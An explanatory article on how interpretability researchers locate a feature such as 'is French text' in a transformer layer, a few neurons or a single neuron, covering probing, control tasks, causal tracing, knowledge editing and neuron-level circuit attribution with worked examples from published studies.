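# Locating a feature in a single neuron, a few neurons or a whole layer of a transformer language model

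## What it means to locate a feature in a layer or in a neuron

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this well on French text, it has to compute numbers that differ between French and other languages. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of such networks, tries to find where those numbers are. The question "where does the model represent that this text is French?" can be answered at two levels of detail, one much finer than the other.

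A feature can be located coarsely, in a layer, or more finely, in one neuron or a handful. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, process text in a stack of layers. A researcher can record the activations of one layer (the numbers it computes on a given input) and train a linear classifier on them, called a dense probe, to distinguish French text from all other text. If the probe does well on layer 3, the activations of that layer taken together carry information about whether the text is French. At the finer level, *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) studies a single neuron that responds to German in a model of the Pythia suite. The neuron is labelled L3.N669, which means neuron 669 of layer 3, with both counts starting at zero.

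### Tokens, layers and neurons

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. From then on it keeps one running vector per token. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in, so after layer ℓ the vector for a token is

h_ℓ = h_0 + the sum of all layer outputs up to and including layer ℓ

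where h_0 is the vector from the initial lookup. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and layers exchange information only through it. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, for instance from an earlier word to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately, and it is the part that contains the neurons. It takes in the residual stream vector h, after a rescaling step that the formula leaves out, and computes

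a = σ(W_in·h + b)

Here W_in is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. In the Pythia models σ is GELU, which stays close to zero for negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Each entry of a is the activation of one neuron. Neuron j has its own row of W_in, which determines what it responds to, and its own offset b_j. A second matrix, W_out, turns a back into a vector of the residual stream's length by multiplying each neuron's fixed output vector by its activation and adding up the results. A neuron "fires" on a token when its activation exceeds a threshold chosen by the researcher.

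The formula is slightly more complicated in newer models such as Llama, OLMo and Gemma, which use gated MLPs. Each neuron in a gated MLP has two input vectors instead of one, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains. The MLP computes a = σ(W_gate·h) ∘ (W_in·h), where ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) defines a neuron's activation as its entry in this product, because that number multiplies the neuron's output vector. Since the second factor can have either sign, a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so "it fires" is ambiguous unless the sign is specified.

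Some papers use "neuron" more loosely, for any entry of any vector in the network. Restricting the term to one unit of an MLP, measured just after the nonlinearity, makes a practical difference. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of units that could reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs while every other unit was held at its average value. Sets drawn from the neuron activations a were about 100 times smaller than sets drawn from the MLP's output, where W_out has already mixed the neurons.

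The Pythia suite, a family of open research models from EleutherAI, illustrates how much more precise it is to locate a feature in a neuron than in a layer. The layer and neuron totals come from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, in which Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched these models for neurons matching over 100 features.

| | Pythia 70M | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 | 32 |
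| Length of the residual stream vector | 512 | 4,096 |
| Neurons per layer | 2,048 | 16,384 |
| Neurons in total | 12,288 | 524,288 |

Pythia 70M has 6 layers and 12,288 neurons, so locating a feature in a single neuron is far more specific than locating it in a layer. The difference grows with model size. One layer of Pythia 6.9B has more neurons than all of Pythia 70M, so naming a layer leaves many more candidate neurons in the larger model. Researchers can also find neurons one by one and then count them by layer. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) does this for Llama-3.1, Mistral Nemo and Aya-Expanse, and finds that neurons specific to one language lie mostly in the later layers, whereas studies of older models had found one cluster early and another late.

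### Why a neuron can mean something by itself

The activations of a layer are a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and many different sets of axes can describe that point equally well. Looking at neurons one at a time therefore makes sense only if the neuron axes are special. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call a set of axes a privileged basis when something in the architecture encourages features to line up with them.

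The elementwise nonlinearity gives individual neurons a special status. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains why by starting with a network that has no nonlinearity, f(x) = xW₁W₂. Inserting a rotation O after the first matrix and undoing it before the second, f(x) = xW₁OO⁻¹W₂, changes the intermediate values but leaves the output the same for every input. The individual entries of those intermediate values therefore have no special status. With an elementwise nonlinearity between the two matrices, undoing the rotation before the second matrix generally no longer restores the original output.

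The axes along which the activation function σ acts affect what the network computes, so training can favour them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and σ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If French text produces the inputs (1, 0) and Python code produces (0, 1), ReLU changes neither. But if we rotate both by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), apply ReLU, and rotate back, French returns to (1, 0) while Python becomes (0.5, 0.5), because ReLU set its negative entry to zero.

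Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream. Layers take from it and add to it through matrix multiplication, so one can rotate every vector in the stream and adjust the adjoining matrices to match. *ARO* (2026) states the exact condition for models with RMSNorm, a common rescaling step: the same rotation must apply to the initial lookup, every layer and the final output, and then the model computes the identical function. Entry 300 of the residual stream is therefore an arbitrary choice of direction, unlike neuron 300 of a layer.

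Trained transformers have a few residual stream coordinates with enormous values, which the rotation argument gives no reason to expect. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, counted 20 to 60 such coordinates, out of 1,280, in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. When they trained a version whose rescaling step is unaffected by rotation, then rotated the finished model at random, its prediction error barely changed. Models trained with random rotations built in also learned just as well as ordinary ones. The model therefore does not need the special coordinates. They tentatively attribute these coordinates to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately and so treats the stored axes differently from all others. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) still gives the same explanation. An unusually large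 coordinate in the residual stream is thus poor evidence that the coordinate stands for something.

A privileged basis makes neurons more likely to line up with features but does not guarantee it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this tendency in the early layers of Pythia 1B. They trained classifiers that each used a single neuron to recognise two-word phrases such as "social security", then repeated the test with randomly mixed axes in place of the neurons. The 50 best neurons predicted the phrases better than the 50 best random axes.

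### Features and how a layer can represent them

A feature is a property of the input that a person could recognise, such as "is French text" or "is Python code". In an example from *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the token "dog" may have the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Usage is not settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the property a concept and keeps "feature" for the structure inside the model that corresponds to it. In either usage, the property differs from its internal representation, and one property can have several representations.

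The usual working assumption is that a feature is represented by a direction in activation space. A direction is a list of weights, one per neuron, and the weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly the feature is present. If only one weight is nonzero, the direction is a single neuron. If several are nonzero, the feature has a distributed representation, which may be lightly distributed over two to five neurons or spread over a tenth of the layer or all of it.

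Those terms describe a feature, whereas "monosemantic" and "polysemantic" describe a neuron. A monosemantic neuron fires for exactly one feature, and a polysemantic neuron fires for several unrelated ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the ideal of an image classifier in which every neuron is monosemantic. One neuron might fire only for the colour red, for example, and another only for a curve that faces left.

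One reason real networks might fall short of this ideal is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions or neurons to hold them. Gurnee and colleagues give a construction for features that never occur together. It represents five features in two dimensions as arrows of length 1.20, spaced at equal angles around a circle. When a feature is present, the two-dimensional activation is its arrow. Each feature is read off by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's arrow, subtracting 0.447, and setting negative results to zero. The result is 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the other four.

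When two features occur together, their readings are wrong. If their arrows are neighbours, both readings are 1.45 instead of 1. If their arrows are two steps apart, both readings are 0, and the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.447. Researchers call this interference, and it suggests why superposition suits features that are rare or mutually exclusive.

Superposition, polysemantic neurons and distributed representations are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but they don't always. If a layer had exactly as many features as neurons, but the feature directions were rotated away from the neuron axes, every neuron would be polysemantic without any superposition. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, each of 100 neurons could represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. This would be superposition, because 100 neurons would represent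 200 features, but each feature would still be in a single neuron. A researcher who looked only at code would conclude that all 100 neurons were monosemantic. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore does not demonstrate superposition, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, though one with a good deal of support.

A neuron that fires for several things may be polysemantic or faceted. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron faceted if the different things it fires for share a meaning. A neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons is a cutlery neuron with three facets, while one that fires for dice and for poetry is polysemantic. One can cluster the texts that make a neuron fire, but a person still has to judge whether two clusters share a meaning, which can be difficult. For example, the French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found also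 fires on French names inside text in other languages. Whether this is a facet of "French" or a second feature depends on what one means by "French".

A feature may also have no neuron specific to it. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) searched ParsBERT, a model for Persian, for neurons specific to particular languages, and found many for Japanese but very few or none for French, English, German and Turkish. The model could be encoding these four languages only weakly, or spreading them over neurons it also uses for other things.

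### Four claims about one neuron

Suppose the search does turn up a neuron, and someone reports that it "represents French". The report could mean any of the following, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The neuron fires if the text is French.
2. The neuron fires only if the text is French.
3. The model uses the neuron when it processes French.
4. No other neurons would have served as well.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The "if" claim, that the neuron fires if the input is French, is about recall, which is the share of French inputs on which the neuron fires. High recall is easy to achieve, because a neuron that fires on every token has perfect recall for French and for every other feature.

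"Only if" concerns precision, which is the share of French inputs among all the inputs on which the neuron fires. Testing it means looking at text that is not French, and the supply of such text is unlimited. "Only if" is hard to prove because the neuron may also fire for something so rare that no ordinary sample contains it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry between "if" and "only if" when they state their goal as finding neurons that fire "if (and ideally only if)" the feature is present.

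Even perfect recall and precision would establish only a correlation between the neuron and the text, because the neuron's output might make no difference to anything downstream. Testing whether it does requires an intervention such as ablation (fixing the neuron's activation at zero or at its average and observing what changes), or at least a measurement of what the neuron contributes to the output. There is evidence of this kind for L3.N669, whose output directly raises the model's scores for common German tokens and leaves those for common English tokens nearly unchanged. By contrast, when Gurnee and colleagues ablated single neurons that tracked facts about people, such as their gender or occupation, the model's answers got hardly any worse. Evidence that a model uses a neuron for a feature also doesn't show that the neuron responds only to that feature, since a model can use a polysemantic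 neuron.

Finding a neuron that represents a feature is little evidence that no other neurons would have served as well, because that claim requires a comparison with every alternative. A k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use at most k neurons, gains nothing from a second neuron that duplicates the first, so it may leave the duplicate out. Pythia 6.9B has 524,287 other neurons to compare with any given one, and about 137 billion pairs of neurons. Barez and colleagues make the same point about a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. Finding this direction does not show that it is the only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

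## Locating a feature by layer

Researchers have two standard ways to find the layer that represents a feature. They can train a dense probe on every layer and compare how well the probes do on text held back from training. Or they can change the activations of a few layers at a time and see what happens to the model's answer. The two methods can point to different layers, because probing shows where the feature can be read from the activations and intervening shows where the activations affect a particular output.

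### Training a probe at every layer

For a feature such as "is French text", the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect texts that are French and texts that are not, and set part of both groups aside for testing.
2. Run the model on every text and record the activations of each layer.
3. Turn each text into a single vector per layer, either by keeping the last token's vector or by averaging over all tokens.
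4. Train one linear classifier per layer to tell the two groups apart.
5. Score each classifier on the texts set aside, and plot the scores against the layers.

In the notation of *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), which applies the method to personality traits, the classifier for layer ℓ is

p_ℓ(y | x) = softmax(W_ℓ·h_ℓ(x) + b_ℓ)

where x is the text, y is its label, h_ℓ(x) is the vector from step 3, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. Each layer has its own weights W_ℓ and offsets b_ℓ, so the classifiers for two layers may rely on quite different directions.

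Probing the last token's vector instead of the average of all the tokens' vectors can change the layer at which a feature seems to appear. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for four abstract concepts, such as ambition and envy, on pairs of short texts that had the same structure but differed in whether they expressed the concept. At layer 0 of Llama-3-8B, before any layer has computed anything, a token's vector depends on that token alone. Probes on the last token's vector scored close to 50% there, or chance, while a probe on the average reached 87% for ambition. The average in effect gave the probe a list of the words in the text, which was mostly enough to detect the concept.

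Averaging activations also hides detail. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe on averaged activations cannot distinguish a feature for French nouns from one for French verbs.

A researcher must also decide which activations to record. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) fits separate probes to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of each layer. A researcher who plans to look at individual neurons next would do better to probe the neuron activations, as Gurnee and colleagues do, because the probe then has one weight per neuron.

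### Reading the curve of scores

A curve of probe scores by layer is easy to misread because the residual stream is a running sum. A direction that separates French from other text at layer 4 still does so at layer 20, unless the layers in between cancel or obscure the difference. A good score at layer 20 therefore does not show whether layer 20 or layer 4 computed the feature. Probing neuron activations has the same problem, since the MLP computes them from the same stream.

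Many curves therefore rise and then stay flat. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) used probes to sort texts into six levels of cognitive demand. Accuracy was already well above chance in the earliest layers, which the paper attributes to word choice, then rose and stayed stable through the last layer. On such a plateau, noise may determine which layer scores highest.

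The onset of a curve is the first layer at which the probe clearly beats chance, and the peak is the layer with the best score. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, measured both for one feature, whether a Qwen2.5 model's answers would differ in meaning if it were asked the same question ten times. They probed 21 depths and scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). They set the onset at the first depth where the score reached 0.65 and remained at least that high at the next depth. Across 24 combinations of model and question set, the onset came on average 7% of the way through the network for factual questions and 28% for mathematics problems.

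A simple baseline weakens much of this apparent finding about where the model does its work. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a classifier on the word statistics of the question, without using a language model, and it outscored the onset probe in 12 of the 24 cases, including 9 of the 11 with factual questions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about obscure subjects, the onset was layer 1 with a score of 0.697, below the 0.788 from word statistics alone. The score peaked at 0.863 in a deeper layer, so that layer did offer more than the words.

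"Is French text" is an extreme case, because a short list of common French words would identify most French sentences. A probe on averaged vectors will probably find an onset at or near layer 0 in almost any model, and that onset reflects French vocabulary more than it reflects the model. The first layer at which the probe beats a classifier given only the words would be more useful to report.

Another check is to apply the probe from one layer to the others. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores for some components of an emotion peaked in very early layers, but the probes from those layers did poorly on later ones. Its authors suspect that the early probes had picked up surface properties such as sentence length. The probes could also transfer poorly because later layers represent the same feature along a different direction.

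Single-number summaries of a curve need care too. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* reports, among other measures, a centre of mass, the average layer index weighted by accuracy:

CoM = Σ ℓ·a_ℓ / Σ a_ℓ

where a_ℓ is the accuracy at layer ℓ. Take a model with layers 0 to 31 and a probe that scores 0.5 up to layer 7 and 0.9 from layer 8 on. The centre of mass is layer 17, although the feature became readable at layer 8. A probe with the same score at every layer would have a centre of mass of 15.5, so the measure barely separates the two cases.

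### Why a high score is weak evidence

A dense probe has thousands of weights and learns from labelled examples, so it may build the feature from parts that the model never combines. Suppose a layer encodes only which word each token is. A probe could learn to give French words high scores and English words low ones, and it would detect French very well even though nothing in the layer represents French. More generally, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses no information about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

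Their remedy is the control task, which a probe can solve only by memorising. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, where each word in a sentence has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared in the training and test text, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb throughout. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 that uses recurrent layers instead of a transformer.

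| Probe | Activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On layer 1, the two probes did equally well on real tags. But the probe with a hidden layer learned random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's accuracy is stronger evidence, although that probe still got 71.2% of the random tags right. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors did almost as well on real tags as either trained layer.

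The best layer also depends on the measure. Layer 1 scores 0.6 points higher on accuracy, but layer 2 scores 5.4 points higher on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1 and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. Layer 2 isn't always more selective, though. When the task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, the simplest probe had a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. Low selectivity also doesn't prove that a feature is absent, because, as Barez and colleagues note, it leaves unclear whether the probe relied on relevant structure or on spurious cues.

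A control can rule out only the shortcut it reproduces. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover the correct answer when transplanted into another run. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

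Abdelwahab and colleagues used a weaker control. They trained probes on randomised labels and tested them on the true ones, and accuracy fell to about 50%. Any probe would score about that, however much it could memorise, because random training labels contain no information about the true test labels. Their other check is more convincing. They compressed the 4,096 numbers at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B to 80 before training the ambition probe, and accuracy fell only from 91% to 80%. With 20 numbers it was still 74%. A probe that small has little capacity to learn the concept itself instead of reading it from the layer. Probes limited to a few neurons have the same advantage.

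Control tasks assume that a representation cannot encode random labels, so any success on them is attributed to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its own method, which replaces the classifier with a prompt, scored 74.48% on random tags and so appeared the least selective, contrary to the paper's other evidence. The objection is reasonable because the random tag depends on the word's identity, which a layer may well encode. Selectivity therefore partly reflects what the layer encodes, as well as what the probe learns.

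Low probe scores are also inconclusive. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a study of image encoders, argues that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation. Under superposition, a linear probe can fail to read a feature that has its own direction, because other features interfere.

### Intervening layer by layer

Even a selective probe cannot show that the model does anything with the information. Causal tracing addresses this by damaging the input and finding which internal states repair the answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it for facts such as the location of the Space Needle. It compares three runs of the model on the same prompt:

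- In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researcher saves every activation.
- In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
- In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites the state at one token and one layer with its clean value and lets the rest of the computation proceed.

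The indirect effect of that state is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a grid of effects. Probabilities differ between models, so later work often divides by the size of the damage:

recovery = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

A value of 0 means that restoring the state did nothing, and 1 means that it repaired the answer completely.

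Meng and colleagues averaged their results across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 points. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them.

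A restored state contains everything that earlier layers have added to the stream, so the grid, like a curve of probe scores, doesn't show which components produced the effect. To find out, Meng and colleagues restored the contributions of the MLPs and of attention separately. At the last subject token, the MLPs' effect peaked at 6.6 points and attention's at 1.6. They also restored states while keeping the MLP outputs at that token corrupted. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The low-layer states evidently mattered because the MLPs in the middle layers later processed them.

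In MLP knockout, unlike in restoration, the researcher starts from a clean run, sets the output of the MLPs in a range of layers to zero, and measures how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. This tests whether the answer depends on those outputs, whereas restoration tests whether clean activations at some layers are enough to bring the answer back. The two tests can give different results. For example, if two groups of layers supply the same information, zeroing either one may lower the log-probability only slightly.

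Tracing and knockout have agreed well in practice. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied both to LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, models that start with a masked answer and fill in its tokens over several steps. The rank correlation between the two methods across layers was 0.95 for LLaDA and 0.98 for Dream. Both pointed to the MLPs of the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token, the same region Meng and colleagues had found in ordinary language models.

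The peak's height is informative, as well as its location. Park and Jo compared LLaDA with LLaMA-3-8B on facts that both models were equally confident about. LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as LLaMA-3-8B's, and they conclude that LLaDA's recall is spread over more layers and positions.

One layer's MLP contributes too little to repair an answer alone, so Park and Jo, following Meng and colleagues, restored windows of ten layers, nearly a third of LLaDA's depth. This locates a feature only to a range of layers. Tracing also requires an answer that depends on the feature and a small number of tokens to corrupt. "The Space Needle" is only a few tokens, but nearly every token in a French paragraph is evidence of French, and adding noise to all of them would also destroy much other information.

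### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues used tracing to decide where to change a fact. Their editing method, ROME, rewrites one weight matrix in the MLP of a chosen layer so that the model gives a new answer, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits at that layer should work best.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the tracing effect at a layer predicts how well an edit there works, and found almost no relation. They took 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J answered correctly, traced each fact through the MLPs in windows of five layers, and edited it separately at nine layers. They measured success by how far an edit raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. Across facts, the correlation between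 tracing effect and edit success was near zero at most layers, and −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

That result is partly due to ROME working well at almost every layer. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other tasks, such as erasing a fact or making the model give the right answer to the noised prompt. Across all methods and tasks, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2%.

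Hase and colleagues explain the finding by distinguishing tracing from editing. Tracing is used to find where a fact is present as the model processes a prompt, while editing depends on where a change would best alter the output. Because each layer adds to a shared stream, an edit at one layer may override what five or ten others contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to do so, a hypothesis they left for others to test.

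Park and Jo returned to the question in June 2026 by moving a four-layer editing window through each model and comparing the share of successful edits with the tracing effect at the same layers. The rank correlation between the two was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, the tracing effect declined after the early-to-middle layers, but edits kept working across a much broader range. Tracing and knockout agreed closely on Dream, so Park and Jo do not attribute the weak correlation there to the localisation methods. They conclude that the components most involved in recalling a fact are not necessarily the best ones to edit, and they chose their own editing layers by trying them.

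The 0.98 correlation for LLaDA is compatible with the 2023 result because the two correlations measure different things. Hase and colleagues held the layer fixed and tested whether facts with stronger traces there were easier to edit. Park and Jo averaged over facts, using different sets for tracing and editing, and compared the shapes of the tracing and editing curves across layers. Those average curves can match perfectly even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit it. A successful edit at a layer is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the feature there.

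### What a layer-level answer leaves unknown

Suppose a selective probe and a causal trace both point to the same layer of Pythia 6.9B. That layer has 16,384 neurons, and the feature might depend on one of them, a dozen or most. Tracing in windows of several layers cannot show how many. Gurnee and colleagues consider causal interventions of this kind too slow or too coarse for precise localisation in large models.

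Those neurons may also carry other information that the probe's score doesn't measure, since the score covers only the texts in the test set. The feature may also be several features that share a label. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to the names of athletes in one sport. A dense probe for "is an athlete" can add such neurons together and score as well as it would if the model had a single neuron for athletes in general. A probe for "is French text" could do the same with separate features for French nouns, French verbs and French place names.

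## What a neuron-level answer adds, and when it is the wrong unit

Locating a feature in particular neurons takes more work than locating it in a layer, and a dense probe is enough for someone who only wants to detect French text. Knowing the particular neurons lets a researcher read from their weights what they respond to and what they write, change their activations without changing the rest of the layer, and trace their effects on other neurons. The neurons may also divide texts differently from the label the researcher began with. All of this depends on the model using a few neurons for the feature, and for some features a direction across many neurons is the better unit.

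### Reading a neuron's input and output

A neuron's row of W_in and its output vector are weights of the model itself, so a researcher can read them without training anything, whereas a dense probe has to learn its direction from labelled examples.

Neurons in gated MLPs are harder to read because each has two input vectors. Let g be the dot product of the residual stream with the neuron's row of W_gate, and u the dot product with its row of W_in, so that a = σ(g)·u. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, and

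a ≈ g·u = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)²

A strongly positive activation of a gated neuron depends mainly on the sum of its two input vectors, and a strongly negative one on their difference. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that these two directions are roughly orthogonal and recommends treating each sign of the neuron as a separate unit. A neuron that fires positively for French might fire negatively for something unrelated. The sum-and-difference approximation works only for strong activations, so it is of little use for interpreting weak ones.

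### Measuring whether a set of neurons is enough

Weights alone don't reveal which of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B matter for a given behaviour. Arora and colleagues searched for the ones behind subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". They measured

m = logit of the right verb − logit of the wrong verb

where a logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. They were looking for a circuit, a set of units and connections that accounts for the behaviour, and they graded each candidate on two scores:

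faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_full is measured on the intact model, and m_none with every unit under study fixed at its average activation. For m_circuit, all of these units except the circuit's are fixed this way, and for m_rest, only the circuit's are. Each value is an average over test sentences. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better.

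Suppose m is 4 in the intact model and 0 with everything ablated. A circuit that gives 3.6 by itself has a faithfulness of 0.9. If m is still 1 after ablating that circuit, its completeness is 0.25.

The two scores can disagree when a model has redundant routes to an answer, as can restoration and knockout of layers. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports such cases in a model with sparse connections. Across 16 prompts in the style of children's stories, circuits of 20 neurons reproduced the probability of the next word almost exactly on average, and ablating those neurons cut that probability to a median of 12% of its original value. But for a few words, including "mirror" and "read", a small circuit reproduced the prediction and much of the probability remained after the circuit was ablated. A high faithfulness score is therefore evidence that a set of neurons is enough to produce a prediction,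 but it doesn't show that the model needs them.

### Estimating each neuron's contribution

Ablating every neuron separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs per sentence. An attribution score estimates a neuron's contribution with much less computation, usually from gradients. The gradient ∂m/∂v is the rate at which m changes as the neuron's activation v changes, and one backward pass computes it for all neurons at once.

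The simplest score multiplies the gradient by the change in activation between two inputs, but it can miss a neuron's effect entirely. Suppose the output measure m rises by 1 as the neuron's activation v goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If v is 0 for the singular sentence and 2 for the plural one, the neuron changes m by 1. But the gradient at v = 2 is zero, so the score is also zero.

Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient along the path between the two activations:

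IG(v) = Δv · (1/n) · Σ ∂m/∂v, with the gradient taken at n steps from v(x′) to v(x)

where x is the original sentence, x′ is the counterpart with the other grammatical number, and Δv = v(x) − v(x′). In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the correct answer. The method needs a backward pass for every step, ten in this study, and its estimates are noisy in deep networks.

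RelP (relevance patching) needs only one backward pass. It computes gradients in a simplified copy of the model:

RelP(v) = Δv · ∂m_simplified/∂v

The copy is identical to the model in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it treats three things as constants, fixed at their values on this input: the divisor in each rescaling step, the attention weights, and the factor by which the nonlinearity scales its input. The remaining computation is linear except where a gated neuron multiplies two inputs. If those inputs are 3 and 4, the output is 12, but multiplying each input by its gradient and adding the results gives 3·4 + 4·3 = 24. RelP halves the gradient there so that the contributions add up to the output.

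Arora and colleagues scored the units on 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence patterns, kept the k highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. They counted a neuron at two token positions as two units. With integrated gradients, circuits made of neuron activations were already a hundred times smaller than those made of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than those made of units from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks whose units can be used instead of neurons. RelP eliminated that remaining difference. A circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful and complete.

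The hundredfold difference also appeared in Gemma 2 2B, and neurons remained competitive with autoencoder units in both Gemma 2 2B and 9B. On Llama, neurons kept their advantage when the researchers scored them without matched pairs, using the activation v(x) in place of Δv. This scoring is more useful for a feature such as French, because a French paragraph has no counterpart that differs only in its language.

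These results are strong evidence that a behaviour can be traced through neurons. They are weaker evidence about features in general, because the test sentences come from templates and vary in one grammatical property. They also don't show that the neurons are monosemantic. A 500-unit circuit for one sentence pattern included L30.N11158, which fires positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

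### Joining neurons into a circuit

Attribution can also score the connection between two neurons, by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by the gradient of the later neuron's activation with respect to it. These scores can show whether a neuron contributes to an answer directly or through other neurons. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many for a person to read.

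In their case study, they asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One way to answer is to go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They kept the 257 neurons whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five most likely next tokens. From these, they hand-picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups.

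| Group | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | L4.N13489, the word in several languages |
| State | 6 | L19.N4478, statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | L5.N8659, various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | L21.N3093 |
| Say a capital | 4 | L23.N8079 |
| Say Austin | 3 | L30.N8371, words ending in "un" |

To test these labels, they multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. Doing this to any group except "state" could change the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the top answer was still a state capital, but of a different state. This is good evidence that the model computes the state before the capital.

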